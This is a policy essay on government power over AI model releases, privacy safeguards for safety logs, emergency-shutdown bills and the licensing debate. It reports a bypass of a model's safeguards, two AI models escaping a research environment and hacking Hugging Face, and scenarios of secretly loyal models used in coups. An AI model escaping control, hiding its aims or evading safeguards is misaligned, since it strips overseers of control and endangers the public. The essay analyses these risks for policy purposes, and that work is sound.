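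But Amazon's findings were a weak basis for withdrawing a model. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The government left all of these models on the market. If Amazon's report was the only evidence, the directive withheld only capabilities that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

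Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's bypass gave users nothing new, but officials also had to consider whether somebody would find a better one and reach the model's more dangerous abilities. The comparison cannot rule that out, and Anthropic itself says perfect resistance is probably impossible. The same worry would apply to every company's models, which is why Anthropic argued that such a standard would halt almost all new releases.

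The earlier dispute makes retaliation plausible. In February Trump threatened Anthropic with the "Full Power of the Presidency" if it did not help agencies to phase out Claude, and Lin later found that the measures announced that day were retaliation. But the Pentagon applied the supply chain label, whereas the Commerce Department sent the June directive, and other parts of the government had been working with Anthropic on Mythos for weeks. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding on the day it arrived. The departments still seemed to disagree about the company in September. According to headlines linked from 杨's report *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, the commerce secretary said that Anthropic had resolved its differences with the government, and the Pentagon replied that the label remained.

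Security concerns therefore probably prompted the directive. The dispute might still explain why officials acted so abruptly and told Anthropic so little. It is unclear who made the decision, whether they had evidence besides Amazon's report, and whether they considered giving Anthropic a few days to fix its filters.

### The order against "woke AI"

The federal government has openly set political conditions on what AI models say, but only for models it buys. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not favour "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. If an agency ends a contract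 because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier must pay for removing the model.

The American order is far narrower than China's content tests, which decide whether a public chatbot may operate at all. A company that refuses the order's terms can still sell to anyone other than the federal government, and the order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Suppliers can also show that they comply by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions they give a model.

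The condition could still affect the public, because training one model for all customers is cheaper than training a separate one for the government. "Neutrality" is also a vague standard. The order uses one side's ideas as its example of bias, so suppliers can tell which answers are likely to cause trouble.

Control over releases would give the government leverage over companies that don't sell to it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and move on to speech. The Center for American Progress likewise says it is easy to imagine the government secretly making demands about content as a condition of release. Neither gives an example of officials making such a demand.

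### Documented and potential abuse

A court has found political abuse in only one of these episodes, the supply chain label, and an appeals court has upheld the parallel label under another law. For the releases, the record shows that officials decided when the public could use a model, with no statute on AI licensing and no published standard to guide them. That is a serious fault in a democracy even if every decision was sensible, but it is not evidence that the decisions were politically motivated.

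According to the Center for American Progress, the administration could choose the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and give it the latest models before an election, while leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own.

The election example is hypothetical, but a political party could plausibly ask for early access to a model to check its own cyber defences, since Russian hackers broke into the Democrats' networks in 2016. It could then use the same model to plan its campaign. The order's stated purpose for early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, seems to exclude political parties, but a request based on security might still be accepted. The developer would help choose the partners and might object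 or tell the press, unless it was waiting for approval of its next model. If the government had to publish the list of partners, the other party could at least complain before the election.

Criticism has come from across the political spectrum. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Cato had already joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the supply chain label. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, ​had signed a separate brief supporting Anthropic with several technology policy groups. Ball's brief concerned the label and came before the June directive, so it doesn't show what Ball thought of the release controls. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration,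 told Politico that officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed. PYMNTS quotes Khan as calling the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* likewise describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

Many of these critics still want the government to be able to block a release. Transformer calls the June system "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release, without agreed tests or thresholds. But it argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks everyone else has to bear. A company that has spent heavily on a model loses money every week it waits, while other people would suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack. Anthropic objected to the directive, but in the same statement it supported a legal power to block unsafe releases,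 provided that the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, the government could still have suspended Fable 5, but it would have had to disclose its action, and Anthropic could have asked a judge whether a bypass that worked just as well on Haiku 4.5 justified the suspension.

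## Ways to keep safety records from being misused

The Center for American Progress wants a right to challenge orders about model releases in court. Such a right helps a company that officials try to block, but it does little for a user whose conversations are already on file. Protecting users means limiting what the records contain and who can read them. Nearly every such limit reduces safety somewhat, because logs that would expose a critic might also help identify an attacker.

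### Thresholds

The simplest protection is to leave most people out of the rules. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in American laws on frontier models, takes about 69 million chip-hours if each of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. Few companies can spend that much on one training run, so a rule that starts there leaves out students, newspapers and campaign groups. But if the cost of an operation halves every two years, which is roughly the past pace for AI chips, a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time:

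| Year | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $139 million | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 2036 | $4 million | 23 × 10²⁶ |

By 2036 a university with a large grant could train a model that exceeds the 10²⁶ compute threshold. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, instead sets its threshold at $100 million worth of computing power. That keeps the number of developers covered small, but by 2036 it would exempt some models trained with more than 20 times as much compute as the 10²⁶ threshold.

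Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. LawAI, a research group on AI law, points out that better algorithms and distillation can make models below a compute threshold dangerous, while some models above it turn out to need no special attention. Somebody therefore has to be able to update the threshold, and whoever can do that can also change it to cover more models. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise the threshold. They would have to review it every two years and publish their reasons, and no change could take effect for 180 days. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave more to officials, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would redefine the covered companies and technology every year.

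### Collecting less

Cloud companies can apply a threshold without looking at a customer's work. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute suits regulation partly because it is easy to measure. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and using methods that preserve privacy. An invoice already lists the type of chip and the hours rented. Multiplying the chip's top speed by those hours gives the most operations the customer could have performed. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a customer who rents 100,000 chip-hours cannot have exceeded 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of the threshold. The cloud company would need to verify the identities only of customers who came close to the threshold.

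A developer could evade this by dividing a training run among several cloud companies, although training is slower when the chips are far apart. To catch such a developer, the companies would have to compare their customers, most obviously through a central list. They could instead use encrypted matching, which reveals only the customers they have in common, but this would miss a developer who used a different front company for each account.

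Chatbot users can present a digital credential instead of a copy of their passport. A government office or bank checks the document once and issues the credential to the user's phone. The user can then prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing a name. The phone can also generate a different pseudonym for each service, which stays the same whenever the user returns. This could let an AI company keep out a banned user without knowing who the user is. OpenAI failed to stop a banned user from coming back in the Tumbler Ridge case. But an AI company that knew users only by pseudonym could not give the police a name if one of them threatened to kill somebody, and a payment card or internet address could still undo the anonymity.

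Deleting records soon after they are made limits how far back a search can go, but it also destroys evidence of attacks that nobody notices for months. A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied for more than four months and covered people who were not involved in the case. Safety bills could also require companies to keep records longer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the system's "telemetry", which the bill does not define and which might include usage logs. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers keep the material behind each safety assessment for at least five years.

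Regulators often need only totals, such as how many accounts tried to get help with a weapon. Even a total can expose somebody if the group is small. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each count. With noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/*ε*, any published figure is at most *e*^*ε* times as likely with a given person's record in the data as without it. If *ε* is 0.1, the noise is typically around ten, and one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

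Adding noise to counts protects individuals much better than it protects groups. A count of 400 families in a district would still be near 400. American officials needed only tables of that kind to find Japanese American neighbourhoods in 1942. A regulator worried about persecution should therefore also avoid publishing or requesting counts by religion, ethnicity or small area.

### Proving a fact without handing over the data

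Cryptography could let a developer prove something about a training run while keeping the data and the model secret. Yonadav Shavit outlined one approach in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A simplified version works like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model. It computes a hash of each saved copy and of the data used since the last one. A hash is a short number that changes if anybody alters the file, and from which nobody can reconstruct the file.
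2. The developer gives the hashes to an inspector, and can no longer change its story without being caught.
3. After training, the inspector picks some stretches of the run at random.
4. A computer in the developer's own building repeats those stretches, starting from the saved copies, and checks that the results match.
5. The inspector takes away only the answer, for example that the run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

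If the developer has faked a share *f* of the stretches and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the stretches are faked and an inspector repeats 60 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is about 95%. In a run of 10,000 stretches, repeating 60 adds 0.6% to the computing. The check covers only runs that the developer declares, so an inspector would also need to know how many chips the company has and account for their time. Chips also differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the inspector has to allow some mismatch, and a developer could hide cheating within it.

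A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check a computation without repeating it. The developer produces a mathematical proof that it ran the computation correctly on the hashed data, and others can check the proof quickly without learning anything else. Producing these proofs takes an enormous amount of computing. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, or roughly ten billion operations, of an image model with ten million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At that rate, a million machines that were each a thousand times faster would take around 300 years to prove a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Cryptographers have probably improved on this since, but proving a whole frontier run is very unlikely to be practical in 2026.

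Signed reports from chips are much closer to everyday use. Some AI chips contain a secret key from the factory and can sign a statement of what software they are running. An outsider could use this statement to check that a server runs a published program that keeps no logs. Nvidia has sold chips with this feature since 2023. However, the owner of a chip can tamper with it, which is a serious flaw when the company under inspection keeps the chips in its own building. In October 2025 researchers showed that, with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they could extract keys from the secure parts of Intel and AMD processors and forge reports that Nvidia's system also relies on.

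All three methods can check only what the inspector thought to test, so they would not reveal an unexpected danger. They also do not limit what an inspector can test for, so China's regulators could use the same mathematics to confirm that a model had passed a political test.

### Dividing control

Encrypting logs and splitting the key among several keyholders can prevent a government that copies the logs from reading them. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each keyholder knows one point on the line. A line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one keyholder alone knows nothing about the key. Any two keyholders can draw the line and find the key. Using curves makes it possible to require three or more keyholders.

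An AI company, a court and an independent ombudsman could each hold a share. Suppose each would give in to an improper demand 10% of the time, and would fail to respond to a genuine emergency 10% of the time:

| Shares needed to read the logs | Improper demand succeeds | Genuine request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder with the whole key | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

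Requiring any two of the three keyholders to agree protects the logs better than relying on a single keyholder, and fewer genuine requests fail. Requiring all three gives the strongest protection, but more than a quarter of genuine requests fail. These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. If one government appoints two of them, or can threaten all three, splitting the key achieves very little. Splitting the key also protects only stored logs. A model has to read a prompt to answer it, so anybody who controls the running service can copy the prompt before it is stored, as the intruders in Athens copied phone calls.

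Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control, where a training run can start only if several parties agree, as a possible way to prevent risky runs. This makes it harder for one careless or corrupt official to let a dangerous run through, but it also gives each party a veto. If each of three authorities independently had a 10% chance of refusing for political reasons, a developer would face a 27% chance of being blocked. To protect companies from political pressure, the law should require several parties to agree before anyone can stop a model, although this would slow the response to an emergency.

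Another way to divide control is to have independent auditors inspect a company's records so that officials don't have to. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending within three years, to hire a licensed auditor to assess their safety measures. The protection is incomplete because the developer and the auditor would have to show the unredacted assessment and its supporting material to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General on request. The developer could remove personal information from the public version of the assessment, but not from the one these officials see.

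The Under Secretary would also license the auditors and could revoke their licences, which would give officials indirect leverage over the audited companies. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress avoids this by letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. An independent board at some distance from the executive could license auditors instead, which would help with both problems.

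### Limits written into law

A ban on secondary use prohibits officials from using records for anything except their original purpose. In American aviation, for example, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able since 1976 to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the aviation regulator may not use the reports to penalise people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports. Because the reports are anonymous, investigators often cannot follow them up later.

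The FRONTIER Act has no comparable ban. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require officials to limit access to incident and risk reports to staff with "a specific need to know". That restricts who may read a report but not what they may do with it, and an immigration or tax investigator might also claim a need to know. A stronger rule would list the permitted uses, keep the reports out of unrelated prosecutions, and let people sue if officials broke it. This rule would sometimes protect a criminal whose conduct came to light only through a safety report.

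Published criteria make it harder for regulators to treat two companies differently. The June 2026 directive came in what the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "a secret letter issued without warning". Clear criteria can help a developer train a model to pass a test without making the model safe, so regulators have a reason to keep the exact questions secret, but they could still publish the subjects and the pass mark. A deadline also helps. If an application counted as approved unless officials objected within 30 days, officials could not hold up a company by doing nothing, though an understaffed office might then let a dangerous model through.

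In the United States, the Constitution limits approval rules too. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it reaches anyone, than of punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and what people write with the model, but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They expect courts to accept a licensing rule for model releases if it has adequate procedural safeguards. Courts would presume that a rule classifying AI research as secret was unconstitutional, and to overcome that presumption the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

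The law on software as speech is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program, and a district court agreed that the rules were a prior restraint. But the case ended without a binding precedent, as Mark and Scher note. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court quickly and carry the burden of proof. If judges applied the same standard to AI models, a regulator could not block a release and wait for the developer to sue.

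### Emergency powers in three bills

Congress has several proposals for stopping a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. It is unfinished and does not name the company (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026), but Anthropic has since promised to revise part of it.

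| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has occurred, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
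| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit | 45 days at first |
| Court review | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | On a petition filed within 60 days | Before any order |
| Other federal action on the same grounds | Barred | Allowed | Barred |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A court could review the evidence only after the Secretary made the order final, which would require a written finding. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before a judge could examine the reasons for them.

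Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June. The order would have had to describe the danger, any fix that would help and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. The Secretary would normally have had to let the company correct the problem first. However, the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions, so a provisional order that lapsed could remain secret.

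The exception for constitutional claims also looks too narrow, because it covers only claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A company that thought a particular order was punishment for its political views might have to wait for a final order before a court would hear its claim. EFF estimates that the Pentagon's sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not stepped in, so a company could suffer serious damage while it waited. Officials could also avoid the bill's limits by giving a different reason for an order, since the bill bars other routes only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the grounds.

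The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials the widest reach. Companies would need the technical ability to suspend any account or user that the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the service's own terms. After an incident, the Secretary could order companies to use this ability. An AI system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to notify affected users where practicable. But the order would have no expiry date, and it would stay in force while a company asked the Secretary to reconsider. A government could use this power to cut off a protest group's access to a model if it could present doing so as part of the response to an incident.

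Anthropic's draft is the hardest to abuse. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court need not consider the harm from leaving the model available. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. Anthropic had an interest in making the power hard to use because it was the main target of that power in June, although its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports giving governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments.

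The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly over who has to act while the facts are unclear. If a model might help somebody release a virus tomorrow, even a fast court could be too slow. That justifies an order lasting a few days, but 45 days without a judge is much longer than such an emergency requires. An order that expired after a week unless a court extended it would be almost as fast. A fourth bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, may pass before any of these. In the autumn Semafor described it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, but its text was not public.

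### Protections that survive a change of government

Legal protections last only as long as the people in power keep them. Executive Order 14409 disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models, and Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that, on paper, Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable 5. But the directive arrived ten days after the president signed the order. Statutes are harder to change, but Congress suspended census confidentiality within four months of Pearl Harbor, and the tax agency dropped a long-standing rule on addresses without a new law.

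| Protection | Who can remove it | What a new government could then obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company, perhaps under pressure | Existing and future records |
| Executive order | The president, in a day | Existing and future records |
| Statute, such as a ban on secondary use | Congress, or officials who ignore it | Existing and future records |
| Split keys | Enough of the keyholders | Existing records, if they cooperate |
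| Deleting records | Nobody, once the records are gone | Future records only |
| Never collecting them | Nobody, for the past | Future records only |

Deleting records, or never collecting them, prevents a hostile government from using them to learn what people did before it took office. But it also reduces safety, because nobody can recover a deleted log when an attack comes to light a year later. The best records to delete are therefore those of ordinary users whom no system has flagged, since these make up most of the data and are the least useful for investigating attacks.

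Keeping less data does not limit a government's power to withhold a permit or have a model shut off. A regulator with only a company's name on file can still delay its next model because of its owner's politics. Companies can already suspend accounts and withdraw models, and they need to be able to for safety, so cryptography cannot remove the leverage this gives a government. Cryptography can require several parties to approve an order, but the rest of the protection has to come from courts, deadlines and officials willing to refuse orders.

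## The dispute over whether licensing is worth the risk

No safeguard eliminates the risk of abuse, so anyone deciding whether to license AI has to weigh the harm licensing might prevent against the harm a government might do with it. The dispute intensified in 2023, when researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed that an authority enforce safety standards for frontier models, possibly through licences. It intensified again in July 2026 over Plan A, which would put the world's AI chips under inspection.

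### Enforcement when training gets cheaper

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, made an argument about cost that runs roughly as follows:

1. People who mean harm will not apply for a licence, so a government has to look for unlicensed training.
2. The cost of training a model with any given ability keeps falling.
3. The number of people who could train such a model therefore keeps growing.
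4. To go on enforcing the licence, the government has to watch all of them.

The two computer scientists concluded that enforcement would need "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". They pointed out that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They also estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. The rental prices they quote imply a cost of $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate is at the low end, but many organisations could afford even the higher figure.

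Whether the last step of the argument follows depends on what the licence is for. A rising threshold keeps the number of licensed developers small, but it would eventually exempt models that have a given dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a virus. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would achieve a delay of a few years at most. Even a short delay can be useful, though, as when Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave organisations time to repair their software.

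Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, expected enforcement of AI licensing to reach people's homes. The chips that train models also run computer games, and in 2023 gamers owned more of this computing power than AI developers did. Volunteers could link their computers over the internet to train a model, so a government would have to watch those too. Howard quoted Yonadav Shavit, who had proposed a way to verify training runs. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he considered ethically unacceptable.

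So far, home computers have not offered a way round the rules. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used specialised AI chips. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret.

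Under Plan A, governments would still act if the production of consumer devices looked likely to double, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. They would either limit production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Neither measure involves watching what people do on their laptops. But Kapoor and Narayanan were right about where regulation could lead, since a rule that began with data centres could reach consumer goods within about a decade.

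### Power for a few companies

Howard also worried about who would control the models:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a pen.
2. Rules that demand such a guarantee will therefore keep the full model from nearly everyone and offer them a restricted service instead.
3. People with the full model can do far more than people with the restricted service.
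4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this gap will itself be dangerous.

Howard expected people who want power to steal models or to seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control them. He wrote that the licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Kapoor and Narayanan listed more ordinary harms. If thousands of apps use one model, a security flaw in it affects them all, and if employers all use the same hiring tool, they may all reject the same candidate. A few companies would also decide what people may discuss with a chatbot, and a government could pressure those companies.

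The second premise is too strong, because licences rarely demand a guarantee. A driving test reduces accidents without proving that a driver will never have one. The third premise fits events better, since in 2026 Anthropic gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. However, much of the concentration would happen without licensing. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million and described how companies with the best models can use them to build better ones. Licensing probably adds to this, since waiting for approval is easier for a large company. It would add less if the rules applied only to companies that are already very large.

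Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead, by checking AI systems in medicine, securing places such as chemical laboratories, and holding people liable for misuse. This would not require a register of developers. Howard argued that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim looks weaker now that two OpenAI models have escaped and hacked Hugging Face, which rules on what customers do with a model would not have covered. Holding people liable after a pandemic would also do little to repair the harm.

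### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a story in which the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. They inspect chip factories and data centres, and each eventually gains the ability to halt the other's chips. Companies must publish the research behind their models.

Séb Krier, an AI company employee who once worked for the British government, objected that states have been responsible for more of history's horrors than commerce has. Plan A includes network taps in data centres and the power to shut down 90% of training compute, which Krier thought would give governments the means for "deep repression and control". The inspections could reveal that a country was breaking the deal, but they were not designed to detect a government abusing it.

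The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government already has such power. It can look into data centres, take over a company's work under the Defense Production Act, and block a model with export controls. The Project argued that the taps would spread power by letting the public and other countries see what American officials can already see.

After June 2026 it is hard to deny that the government can block a model. But each time it uses these powers, it risks a fight with the company in the press or in court, and Anthropic won one of its two cases over the supply chain label. Permanent taps and switches would make each use easier. Transparency would protect companies better than it would protect their users. With public training records, outsiders could have examined whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals, but those records wouldn't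 show that the police had searched a critic's conversations.

Plan A promises that some consumer AI services will store no conversations. However, the firm guarantee covers computing equal to only 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the plan allows up to 100 billion to run without that guarantee. A government could also keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules. Alexander, who defends Plan A, concedes that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

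Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that an American president could impose the plan, because Congress, the courts and the Senate's role in treaties stand in the way. These obstacles also protect people from abuse. If a crisis were severe enough to remove them, the new inspection system would begin with fewer checks than the plan's proponents imagine. Friedman adds that AI could further concentrate power in China's party-state, where such checks are already weak.

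In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that the state will take control of AI whatever critics say, as officials respond to one danger after another. The realistic aim would then be to divide that control among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators before the intelligence agencies have all of it. If Leicht is right, refusing to pass a licensing law would do little to reduce the risk, because officials would take control without one. But the prediction rests heavily on a few months of events in the United States, where the government soon lifted its export controls on Fable 5.

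### Chips and controlled medicines

Alexander's main argument compares Plan A with the way the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. The country already registers and inspects the factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that buy them. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14, and the country has not become a surveillance state. Plan A would treat chip factories, their customers and data centres in much the same way. Alexander therefore expects it to make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of American industries, but to have little effect on most people's freedom.

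The medicine rules do reach ordinary people. As Alexander mentions, pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Every American state now has one, and the police can often search it too. In 2013 a detective in a suburb of Salt Lake City was investigating the theft of painkillers from ambulances. He searched the prescription records of 480 fire service employees without a warrant. Prosecutors charged two of them over their own prescriptions, but the charges were later dismissed. Utah began requiring a warrant in 2015. Oregon already required a court order, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal drug agents could use their own subpoenas instead.

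This is a familiar kind of function creep, and it could aid repression. For example, testosterone is a controlled medicine, so the databases list many transgender men. A state government hostile to them could use those records to identify them without building a new register.

Chip rules have no direct equivalent of the patient, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and few people own one. The comparison supports Alexander if the rules apply only to data centres, but it is a reason not to extend them to the people who use AI. Alexander replies that companies already monitor those people, as OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge case. That is true, but a legal duty to monitor them would make the practice harder to end.

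A government also has little political reason to pressure a Xanax factory, but an AI company's products answer questions about the government, and power over chips gives the government indirect power over those answers.

Alexander accepts that Plan A would reduce freedom in one way, by banning the training of new open-weight models from 2030. People can use these models without leaving a log with any company. Few people currently run one, and companies may stop giving them away if training costs rise to $10 billion. But even people who never use private software benefit from being able to switch to it if their government becomes more threatening.

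### AI-enabled coups

The objections so far assume that power would stay reasonably dispersed without licensing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) questions that assumption. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could replace these people, whoever controlled the AI could seize a country without their help. A small group might do this even in an established democracy.

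The research organisation describes three routes. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys one person. A company executive could train models to be secretly loyal, use them to build the next generation, and wait for the armed forces to buy them. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Any of these would remove the punisher's dilemma, because the regime would no longer depend on human enforcers who can demand more when it is in trouble.

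Licensing could help against secret loyalties by giving auditors the right to inspect a model and its training data. Forethought recommends such audits and more government oversight of AI developers, but it also counts heads of state among the likely plotters and lists government centralisation among the causes of concentrated power. It advises against a single national AI project unless other risks make one necessary, and it wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. Its argument therefore supports inspections but counts against any licence that leaves only one or two companies in business.

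No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI much more capable than the models of April 2025. In small demonstrations, researchers have trained models that hide their aims, but nobody has shown that a secret loyalty could survive several generations of training and military testing.

### Total surveillance or lasting tyranny

Two philosophical arguments sit at the extremes of the dispute. In the first, Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless humanity acquires much stronger means of preventing it. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's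 population as devastation.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that if someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city with common materials, more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. That is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Officials could not withdraw the materials or keep the method secret for long, so the only general remedy left would be to intercept people while they prepare. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. At $140 per person, watching the whole world would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

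Such a system would have a worse version of the IJOP's base-rate problem. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, it would flag eight million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each dangerous person. Bostrom's proposal includes human and AI supervision of the officers to prevent abuse, but close monitoring did not keep Xinjiang's police honest.

Bostrom does not recommend the freedom tag. His paper deliberately leaves out most of the case against the tag and concludes only that there is a reason for more surveillance. In a passage quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he says the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable ...".

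The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds that few people want a global catastrophe. Bostrom's partial answer is that a few could be enough. Since nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, halving the number of people who want one might reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5% or 10%.

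The economist Bryan Caplan took the opposite danger, a lasting totalitarian world government, just as seriously. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asked why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which tried to remake human nature and killed over 100 million civilians, did not last longer. He argued that Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions starved, so failure alone did not end these regimes. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, new leaders relaxed the system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours, so it might last indefinitely.

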